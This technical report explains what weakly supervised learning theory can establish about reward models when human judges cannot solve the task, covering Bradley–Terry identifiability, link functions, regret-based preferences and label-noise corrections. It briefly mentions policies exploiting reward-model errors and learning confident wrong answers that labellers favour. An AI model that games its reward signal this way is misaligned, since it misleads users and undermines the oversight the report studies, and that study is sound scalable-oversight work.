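# What weakly supervised learning theory can and cannot do for reward models when human knowledge is limited

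## What does a reward model learn, and from what feedback?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an AI system's output and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for better outputs. Developers use it to train the system or to select among its outputs. They need it because for many tasks nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Training a system with a reward model learned from such judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used when a program can check the answer, so human judgment matters most for tasks without such a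 check.

Weakly supervised learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies how to recover a correct predictor from incomplete labels. It is relevant to reward models when the people who judge an AI system's outputs cannot tell which output is right.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and the outline of its method is still standard. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of four outputs contains six preference comparisons (judgments that one of two outputs is better than the other), and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team trained a reward model with six billion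 parameters on rankings for some 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model answered prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The language model in this step is called the policy, meaning a distribution over outputs for each input. The training objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the fine-tuned model it started from, because a policy optimised too strongly for the score begins to exploit the reward model's errors.

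The step from comparisons to numbers rests on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of preferring one output is the logistic function of the difference in reward. For a dataset of $N$ comparisons, where $y_i^+$ is the output that the labeller preferred for prompt $x_i$ and $y_i^-$ the one that the labeller rejected, the likelihood is

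$$L(r)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The link function $\sigma$ turns a reward difference into a choice probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 5 to every answer's reward changes no probability. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged 0.

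A reward model learns to predict which output a labeller will choose. In the InstructGPT data, two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 70%. All three figures measure agreement with people, not whether the preferred answer was true.

The gap matters because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that 70% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that is free to fit this pair reaches its highest likelihood when $\sigma$ of the reward difference equals 0.7, so the wrong answer's reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Ten times as many comparisons from the same labellers would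 make the estimate of this difference more precise, but the wrong answer would still have the higher reward, and the policy would learn to give it.

### One question and five kinds of feedback

Suppose a medical question has four candidate answers, A to D, and C is right. The people judging the answers are conscientious but cannot solve the case, though they may still know something useful. One recognises a drug that A relies on and knows that this patient cannot take it. Another has seen similar cases and would bet on B or C. The rest of this report refers repeatedly to five forms of feedback.

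| Feedback | Name | What it leaves open, if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "A is better than B" | preference comparison | A, C or D may be right |
| "It is B or C" | candidate set, or partial label | B or C may be right |
| "It is not A" | complementary label | B, C or D may be right |
| A user copies the answer | positive label in positive-unlabeled data | nothing about the copied answer, everything about answers that nobody copied |
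| "Three of these four answers were right" | total for a bag | any one of the four may be the wrong one |

In the last row, the "four answers" are an AI system's answers to four separate questions, including ours. A bag is a group of items for which the learner sees only the total or the share of positives. The total would be useless for options A to D, since we already know that exactly one of them is right. The comparison "A is better than B" rules out B only if the judge's standard is correctness, and often it is not. Both answers are wrong here, and the judge may have preferred A because it seemed better written.

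All five are weak labels, meaning feedback that carries some information about the true label without stating it. They are also familiar in RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists single-output critiques, numerical ratings, corrections, free text and implicit feedback alongside comparisons, and copying an answer is a form of implicit feedback. Comparisons dominate mainly because they are simple to collect and the Bradley–Terry model provides a ready-made loss for them.

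The table's heading includes the condition "if it is correct", and many of the problems discussed later arise when that condition fails. A judge who cannot solve the case may well say "it is B or D" when the answer is neither. By the standard definition, "B or D" is then not a candidate set, because a candidate set contains the true label.

### When does weak feedback determine the answer?

The theory compares predictors by their risk. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, give the usual definition: a loss function $\ell$ states how bad it is to predict $f(x)$ when the true label is $y$, and the risk is the expected loss over the whole population of items,

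$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. We can estimate the risk by averaging the loss over a sample with true labels. When we have only weak labels, the true label $y$ is missing, so we need another method to estimate the risk. Three properties describe how well such a method works.

- A quantity is **identifiable** if the distribution of the feedback determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it.
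- A learning method is **consistent** if its result approaches the best possible one as data grow.
- An **unbiased risk estimator** is a quantity that one can compute from weak labels alone and whose expected value equals the risk on true labels.

Identifiability concerns the feedback, whereas consistency concerns what somebody does with it, and the two can come apart. An example from Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, who propose to check AI systems by means of specialists' rejections, makes this plain in one line of arithmetic. An AI system answers many four-option questions and gets 70% right, a figure that we do not know. For each question we learn one wrong option, drawn at random from the three. The obvious method is to count how often the system's answer avoids the option that we know to be wrong. Right answers always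 avoid it, and wrong answers avoid it two times in three, so the count comes to

70% + ⅔ × 30% = 90%.

With a million more labels, the naive method would still give about 90%. The accuracy can be identified from the same feedback, because it equals three times the share minus 2, which is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. This corrected estimate is unbiased at any sample size and converges to the true accuracy as the sample grows.

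The correction works only because the rejected option is picked at random from the wrong ones. Suppose people always reject the most absurd option, which the system never chooses. The system's answers then avoid the rejected option 100% of the time, and the formula gives 3 × 1 − 2 = 1 whether the system is right in 30% of cases or 90%. The system's accuracy can no longer be identified from the labels, even though they are all true.

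The same difficulty arises when the feedback is whether users copy an answer. Suppose users copy 18% of an assistant's answers and only ever copy right ones. This could happen if 90% of the answers are right and users copy one in five of those, or if 30% are right and users copy three in five. Bekker and Davis (2018) show in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that knowing either the share of positives (here, right answers) or the rate at which positives are labeled (here, copied) is enough to work out the other. Estimating either from such data requires a further assumption. Weakly supervised learning relies on assumptions for much of the information that true labels would otherwise provide.

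Unbiasedness and consistency are also separate properties, and theorists sometimes give up unbiasedness while keeping consistency. An unbiased risk estimate from weak labels often contains subtracted terms, like the "minus 2" above, so on a finite sample it can fall below zero even though the loss itself cannot. Training a flexible model such as a deep network can push the estimate below zero, and the model then overfits badly. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the terms that can turn negative with, for instance, their absolute values. The corrected estimator slightly overstates the risk, by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the sample size. They describe it as "biased yet consistent", and in practice it is usually a better choice than the unbiased estimator.

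### Why researchers first wanted weak labels

Researchers developed learning from complementary labels and candidate sets to reduce labelling costs. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, note that finding the correct class in a long list is slow, while naming a class to which the item does not belong takes less effort. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) adds that a respondent who struggles to give the true answer to a question may find it less mentally demanding to give some incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues likewise describe learning from candidate sets as a way to reduce labelling costs in exchange for not knowing the true label. Their test data include examples of cheap candidate sets. A press photograph has a caption with several names, and each face presumably belongs to one of them. A ten-second recording of birdsong comes with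 a list of the species that sing in it.

The other two lines stem less from cost than from how records are made. According to Bekker and Davis, positive-unlabeled data arise because many archives contain only positives. A click marks an advertisement as interesting, but a missing click doesn't show that the advertisement was uninteresting. A medical record lists the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but seldom those the patient does not have. Ecologists have the same problem with sightings of a species, an example used in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), because the animal may live in places where no one has recorded it. Totals over groups come largely from public statistics. In *On Learning from Label Proportions*, Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) cite votes by district and diagnoses by postal area, and they point out that a model which recovers individual labels from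 such totals is useful but also threatens privacy. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) considers a data holder who deliberately releases only group averages; larger groups protect individuals' privacy better but produce worse models.

In nearly all of these cases, someone knows the true label or could find it out. A friend would recognise the face in the photograph, the voter knows how she voted, and a blood test would show whether the patient has diabetes. Weak labels are a substitute for true labels that are expensive, private or missing from the data.

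For our medical question, by contrast, no labeller the developer can afford knows that the answer is C, which changes how the weak labels come about. An annotator who sees that a picture shows a cat can say "not a dog" as easily as "not a horse", and a well-designed task can make that choice random. Someone who cannot solve the medical case rejects whatever looks wrong to them, so they will tend to keep a plausible wrong answer and may reject an unfamiliar right one.

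The change also removes the correct labels that the field has tacitly relied on. Wang and colleagues observe that most algorithms for candidate sets tune their settings on a validation set with correct labels, although the problem as originally defined allows no such set. Some methods for complementary labels also need correctly labelled examples to estimate the transition matrix, the table of probabilities of each weak label given each true label. A team that is short of money can still buy a few hundred correct labels for these purposes, but there are none to buy when nobody can answer the team's questions, and the team may not find out that its method has failed.

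Reward models are also used differently from the classifiers that the theory mostly concerns. Those classifiers label items from a fixed population, whereas a reward model is used to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch between how the reward is fitted and how it is used can lead to worse policies than the fit would suggest.

A typical theorem about weak labels shows that, if the labels arise in a certain way, a certain method approaches the lowest possible risk as the amount of data grows. The mathematics is the same whether the labels were used to save money or were the only ones available. But it is uncertain which proofs still apply to reward models when people cannot solve the problem themselves. Their labels may not arise in the way the theorem assumes, and low risk on a fixed population may not be enough once a policy trains on the reward model.

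## What do pairwise comparisons determine about a reward, given unlimited data?

Knowing how much ordinary preference comparisons can reveal about a reward at best helps us assess what weaker feedback can do. Suppose people have compared the answers to a prompt so many times that we know the exact probability of every choice, and that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. There is then no sampling error or model misfit, so anything we still cannot determine about the reward is information that the comparisons do not contain.

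### Differences without levels

If people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $p$, we can solve the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in reward:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In our medical question, suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 88% prefer C to A. Then A's reward is about 1 above B's, and C's is about 2 above A's. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for B, A and C fit these figures, as do the same rewards plus any constant, because the zero point is arbitrary. Setting it is a convention and adds no knowledge. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual choices, which are to make the rewards sum to zero or to set one chosen item's reward to zero.

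The model can also be tested against the data. Since C's reward is 3 above B's, the model predicts that about 95% of people prefer C to B. Four answers form six pairs but have only three independent differences in reward, so three of the probabilities determine the other three. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no reward function reproduces them, so there is no reward to identify.

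The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. When people compare only answers to the same prompt, we can add any function $c(x)$ of the prompt to the reward without changing any choice probability. We therefore can't use the scores to tell whether an assistant's answer to the medical question is better than its answer to a question about tax.

Comparisons determine all the reward differences within one prompt only if they connect all the answers. We can represent them as a graph, with a point for each answer and a line between any two that people have compared. If people compared only A with B and C with D, the graph has two separate pieces. We can add a different constant to the rewards in each piece without contradicting the comparisons, so we don't know whether C is better than A. Comparing B with C would connect the pieces, because we could then add the differences along the chain.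 *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of items, the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every line grows without limit.

A finite sample has to meet a stricter condition, which Ford found in 1957 and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates. A chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. If C has won all ten of its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as C's reward goes to infinity, so no maximum-likelihood estimate exists.

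The comparisons used to train reward models are far from forming a connected graph. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that $N$ outputs typically come with only $N/2$ comparisons, so each output appears once and the graph consists of isolated pairs. They contrast this with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on 1.7 million comparisons. Reward models can still work without a connected graph because the reward is a function of features of the text, so comparing two answers also gives information about similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that if these features are known and the true reward varies smoothly enough with them, the reward differences that a neural network learns converge to the true ones.

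Their guarantee covers only pairs like those that people compared, so comparisons within prompts still leave each prompt's constant $c(x)$ undetermined. They see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts would determine the constants. But someone would then have to judge whether a good sonnet is better than a mediocre diagnosis, and it isn't clear what an answer would mean.

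### The scale depends on the noise

The formula above takes for granted how random people's choices are. A more general version divides the reward difference by a temperature $\tau$:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\tau}\right).$$

A higher temperature means more random choices. A 73% preference fits a reward difference of 1 at temperature 1 or a difference of 10 at temperature 10. If we don't know the temperature, comparisons leave the reward's scale undetermined as well as its zero point. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) builds rewards as weighted sums of several criteria and notes that multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same factor changes no choice probability. It fixes the scale by requiring the weights to sum to 1, which is again a convention.

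Measuring the scale requires information beyond the choices. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each answer has its own noise level, and two additional labels on each answer make it possible to recover both the rewards and the noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the scale for a prompt can be recovered from comparisons with known margins, fixed in units of reward, if the comparisons form a suitable loop such as A–B, B–C and A–C.

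An unknown temperature shared by all comparisons leaves one more number undetermined, the reward's scale. Much more is undetermined if the noise can differ from pair to pair. A 73% preference might then reflect a large difference that hurried judges often missed, or a tiny one that careful judges mostly caught. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that in this case every reward function with the right order on the compared pairs fits the data equally well. If judges may also have a default leaning on each pair that decides their choice when they pay little attention, then every reward function fits equally well, whatever its order. More comparisons or a larger network can't distinguish these reward functions, because they all have the same likelihood.

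### Why the constant cancels in training and the scale does not

How much this ignorance matters depends on what one does with the reward. In RLHF the penalty for drifting from the starting model, here called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a single prompt the objective is

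$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this definition for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$. Adding $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of $\pi^*$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so it does not change $\pi^*$. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$.

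Suppose the reference policy gives answer A with probability 80% and C with 20%, C's reward is 2 higher than A's, and $\beta=1$. The best policy then gives C with probability 65%. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves that probability unchanged. Doubling both rewards raises it to 93%, and halving them lowers it to 40%.

A reward scale that is wrong by the same factor on every prompt does little harm, because developers choose $\beta$ by trial. An error that varies between prompts is harder to correct. If judges know little medicine and choose more randomly on medical prompts, with a temperature of 2 where the reward model assumes 1, the model learns a reward difference of 1 instead of 2. In the example, the policy then gives C 40% of the time instead of 65%. Changing $\beta$ to correct this would distort the policy on other prompts.

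The constant is harmless here because the policy can't choose its prompt and gets one reward per answer. It can change which policy is best when rewards arrive at every step and the policy decides how many steps to take. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent that gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step turns −1 into +1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. Comparisons between stretches of behaviour of equal length are the same under both rewards, because the change adds the same amount to both totals.

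### Which ambiguities change the best policy?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) answers this question for multi-step behaviour. It examines which changes to the reward leave the data the same, and which leave the intended result the same. If every change that preserves the data also preserves the result, the data are enough to determine that result, even though they do not identify the reward.

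In their setting an agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ by an action $a$ and gets a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A trajectory is a sequence of such steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor $\gamma<1$. The most important change is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

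The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, all the extra terms cancel except the first, so the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If all possible starting states have the same potential, every return changes by the same constant, and comparisons between whole trajectories stay the same. This is the many-step version of the constant in the Bradley–Terry model. The change in return doesn't affect which policy is best, because the agent can't change where it starts.

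The results below assume unlimited data, and for the noisy comparisons also logistic noise with a known temperature.

| Feedback | What remains open about the reward | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of trajectories | Only the reward of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starts; the reward of steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
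| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale; in some environments every change that keeps the order of single-step rewards and the zero point | Not always |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | As for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, and also the scale | Yes |

Comparing fragments reveals so much about the reward because a fragment can be a single step or empty, and an empty fragment has a return of zero. Comparing a step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens, determines the reward's zero point, which would otherwise be unknown. People probably couldn't answer such questions reliably.

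The table also shows that noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than error-free ones. People make more mistakes when two options are close, so the error rate can be used to infer how much the options differ in reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. They also limit the positive results to a fixed environment. If the agent later moves to an environment where it can reach very different states, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

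### An unknown link function

Nobody has established that human choices follow the logistic function. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that a different link function can lead to a different best action, using an example with three outcomes. People prefer $s_1$ to $s_2$ with probability 0.7, $s_2$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.8, and $s_1$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.903. The logistic function and a piecewise linear function both reproduce these probabilities. The piecewise linear function equals $0.5+x$ for reward differences $x$ between 0 and 0.3, and its slope falls to 0.516 beyond 0.3. It gives 0.7 at a difference of 0.2, 0.8 at 0.3 and 0.903 at 0.5.

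Now the agent must choose between action $b$, which always leads to $s_2$, and action $a$, which leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.39.

| | Reward under the logistic link | Reward under the straight-line link |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| $s_2$ (action $b$) | 0 | 0 |
| $s_3$ | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Gamble (action $a$) | 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024 | 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = +0.005 |

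The safe action is better under the logistic link and the gamble is better under the other, so knowing all the choice probabilities exactly doesn't determine which action is better. (The published proof has the two weights swapped, which would make the safe action better in both cases.)

In this example, though, the two recommendations differ only when the probability of $s_1$ is between 0.6, where the gamble breaks even under the second link, and 0.621, where it breaks even under the first. More outcomes would also narrow the choice of link function. Any second link function has to transform the reward differences in a way that preserves their sums, as here 0.847 + 1.386 becomes 0.2 + 0.3. With three outcomes, there is only one such sum to preserve. If the rewards of the outcomes filled an interval, the only continuous transformation that preserved every sum would multiply all differences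 by the same factor, so unlimited data would determine the link function up to scale.

Real data are far from that limit. Given the first two probabilities, the logistic function predicts 0.903 for the third, and a common alternative, the cumulative normal distribution, predicts 0.914. Telling the two functions apart would take roughly 3,000 comparisons of that one pair, even if we knew the first two probabilities exactly, but a typical reward dataset compares each pair once. The reasoning also requires every pair and every judge to share one link function.

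### When everybody agrees

The problem is worst when the judges never disagree, because their choices then reveal only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. Wang, Liu and Jin also consider the case where everybody prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$, $s_2$ to $s_3$, and $s_1$ to $s_3$. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. A gamble with even chances of $s_1$ and $s_3$ is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, while a certain $s_2$ is worth 0 under both, so the choices don't determine whether the gamble is better than $s_2$.

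Near-unanimity causes a milder version of the same problem. For a pair that people compare $n$ times, the variance of the estimated reward difference is roughly $1/(n\,p(1-p))$. It therefore takes about 38 times as many comparisons to measure a difference of 5, where more than 99% of people agree, as precisely as a difference close to 0. Wang, Liu and Jin exclude such cases by assuming that the link function is known and its slope never falls below some positive number. They show that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then find a nearly optimal policy from comparisons, with no more trials in the environment than it would need if it received the rewards directly.

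Even when reward distances are available, they don't necessarily measure how much better one answer is than another. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry model: each answer has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. A large reward difference then means that the true values are far apart compared with the spread of biases. But if everybody prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the model will assign a huge difference to a trivial improvement, because judgments of this pair are much less noisy than the model assumes. When annotators have systematically different tastes, the distances are even harder to interpret.

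### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

So far the judges have compared what each stretch of behaviour achieved. Knox and colleagues call this the partial return model: people tend to prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. They propose that people look instead at regret, meaning how much worse the segment's decisions were than the best available ones. If $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return after taking action $a$ there, then

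$$\text{regret}=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

In the second model, the probability that a segment is preferred is the logistic function of the other segment's regret minus its own. For example, the agent that gets a reward of −1 for each step could take two steps towards the goal or two steps away from it. Both segments have a reward sum of −2, so the first model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have no regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, because the agent loses 1 on the step and 1 more on the longer way back, so the two steps away have a total regret of 4. The second model therefore predicts that the steps towards the goal are preferred with probability 98%.

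Regret also carries information that reward sums lack. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the set of best policies, even without noise. For example, a judge might compare a safe action worth 0 with a risky one that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. Judges who look at reward sums rank winning above safety and safety above losing with either prize, so their rankings don't show which action is better. Judges who look at regret do show this, because they would favor the risky action at 11 even if it lost, and the safe action at 9 even if the risky one won.

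However, such judges have to know which decision is right. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic when people have less expertise. The judges in our medical question lack this knowledge, so the better guarantee is least likely to apply where human knowledge is most limited.

Their evidence from people comes from a small delivery game on a grid, whose rewards they had explained to the participants. On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the reward-sum model, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model's advantage was modest, since it gave the choices people made a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the reward-sum model. Both models led to nearly optimal policies with large training sets, but the regret model did so more often with small ones.

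Which preference model people follow depends partly on how they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed participants in a similar game either the reward sum or the regret of each segment, and their choices moved towards the model that used the quantity shown. Teaching people to compute the quantity themselves also worked, but only the training for reward sums carried over to a new game with different rewards. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out. They also note that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the two preference models. The difference matters more for agents that work through many steps, where a judge has to decide whether to reward a good outcome or a good decision.

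### When the right order is enough

To pick the best of several answers to one prompt, one doesn't need to know the constant, the scale or the link function. It is enough that the learned reward and the true reward rank any two outputs in the same order, a property Sun and colleagues call order consistency. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for three answers lead to the same choice as rewards of 0, 10 and 11. One can even replace the Bradley–Terry formula with an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether an answer won its comparison, and use the classifier's output as the score.

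Knowing the order of rewards is not enough when a gain in one place has to be weighed against a loss in another. Gambles are one such case, and the KL penalty is another, because the sizes of the reward differences determine how far the policy moves. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this for the choice between two policies that are each better on a different prompt. The order within each prompt doesn't determine which policy is better overall, but Bradley–Terry differences do if the scale is the same on both prompts. For example, if the prompts are equally common, a policy that is better by 0.5 on one and worse by 2 on the other is worse on average. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels because both policies answer both prompts.

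Order is also easier to learn than distance. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators choose the truly better output at least half the time, and more often as the true difference in reward grows. For any pair where they choose it more than half the time, a majority vote over unlimited comparisons gives the right order, whatever the link function. Sun and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how often a learned model's order matches the true one. The bound requires the model to agree with the annotators on more than 85% of comparisons. The InstructGPT reward models agreed on 72%, so the bound offers no assurance for data of that kind.

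The assumption about annotators is the more serious limitation. It fails in the earlier example, where 70% of annotators prefer the confident wrong answer. Majority voting then ranks the wrong answer above the correct one, and nothing in the comparisons shows this error.

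## When can a weak label stand in for the true one?

Knowing how annotators err can reveal a mistake that most of them share. If we know how often each true label leads to each weak label, we can work backwards from the distribution of weak labels to that of the true ones. Most consistency proofs in weakly supervised learning rest on this step, and it applies to preference comparisons too.

### Working backwards from the labels

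For an item $x$, let the vector $p$ hold the probabilities of the true labels and $q$ those of the weak labels. The transition matrix $T$ has a row for each weak label and a column for each true label, and its entry $T_{wy}$ is the probability of weak label $w$ when the true label is $y$. Adding up all the ways in which each weak label can arise gives

$$q=Tp.$$

*Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama, 2021) calls $T$ reconstructible if it has a left inverse, a matrix $R$ with $RT=I$. Multiplying both sides of $q=Tp$ by $R$ gives $p=Rq$, so the true distribution is identifiable. A left inverse exists when no column of $T$ is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many possible weak labels as possible true ones.

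For example, suppose medical questions have three possible answers, and a nurse names the right one 60% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Then

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&2&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that, among cases with a given set of symptoms, the right answer is A in 50%, B in 30% and C in 20%. The nurse will then say A in 40%, B in 32% and C in 28%. Applying the first row of $R$ to the nurse's percentages recovers the true share of A, 2 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.32 − 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.50. If the nurse guesses at random, every entry in her matrix is ⅓, so the matrix has no inverse and her answers carry no information about the right ones.

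This calculation assumes that the nurse's error rates depend only on which answer is right, not on the case. Yoshida and colleagues note that $T$ may in principle vary from item to item, but then we would have to know it for each one.

The same matrix $R$ corrects the loss used in training. For a weak label $w$, define

$$\tilde\ell(f(x),w)=\sum_y R_{yw}\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

If the true label is $y$, the average of this corrected loss over the weak labels is

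$$\sum_w T_{wy}\,\tilde\ell(f(x),w)=\sum_{y'}(RT)_{y'y}\,\ell(f(x),y')=\ell(f(x),y).$$

The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true loss, whatever loss function we start from. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) call this method backward correction in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*.

Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. The loss is then 0.36 if A is right, 1.61 if B is right and 2.30 if C is right. When the nurse says A, the corrected loss is 2 × 0.36 − 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −1.24. It is 1.89 when she says B and 3.62 when she says C. If A is right, the average corrected loss is 0.6 × (−1.24) + 0.2 × 1.89 + 0.2 × 3.62 = 0.36, which equals the true loss. But the individual values range from −1.24 to 3.62, and one is negative although the true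 loss never is.

### Passing the prediction forward

Forward correction avoids inverting $T$. It multiplies the model's prediction by $T$ to predict the nurse's answer, then compares that prediction with her actual answer. In the example, the predicted probabilities of her answering A, B and C are 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24. If she answers A, the loss is −ln 0.48 = 0.73. This loss can't be negative, because it is an ordinary loss for predicting the nurse's answers.

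Patrini and colleagues prove that, with forward correction, the corrected loss on weak labels has the same minimizer as the original loss on true labels. This is a weaker property than unbiasedness, since if A is right in the example, the corrected loss averages 0.98, whereas an unbiased one would average 0.36. The minimizers match because the best prediction of the nurse's answers is $q$, and if $T$ is invertible, only the true distribution $p$ leads to $q$. The proof needs a model flexible enough to represent $p$ and a proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

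Both corrections were tested on images with deliberately wrong labels. In one test on handwritten digits, 60% of the images of five digits received the label of a similar digit. In another, on 100 kinds of object, 60% of the labels were changed to a related class.

| Accuracy (%) | Handwritten digits | 100 kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, no correction | 97.9 | 68.5 |
| Wrong labels, no correction | 53.0 | 17.1 |
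| Wrong labels, backward correction | 93.0 | 36.8 |
| Wrong labels, forward correction | 97.3 | 68.4 |
| Wrong labels, forward correction with estimated matrix | 64.9 | 15.9 |

Most labels in the affected classes were wrong, yet forward correction with the right matrix of error rates almost fully made up for it. The method requires the error rates, but it doesn't require most labels to be right. When Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from the mislabeled data, most or all of the benefit disappeared in these two tests, though the estimate worked better in several others. They suspect that backward correction did worse because of the matrix inversion or because the changed loss is harder to optimize, since both corrections have the same guarantee with unlimited data.

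### How far the method reaches

Chiang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning*, show that fifteen kinds of weak label, which researchers had mostly studied separately, can all be treated as contamination of the true distribution. In some settings, such as the nurse's answers, the true label turns into another label at random. In others, the data come in groups that mix the classes in different proportions. Another type, which fits neither description, gives the learner a confidence for each item. Researchers can approach new kinds of feedback the same way, by writing down how the contamination arises and then undoing it.

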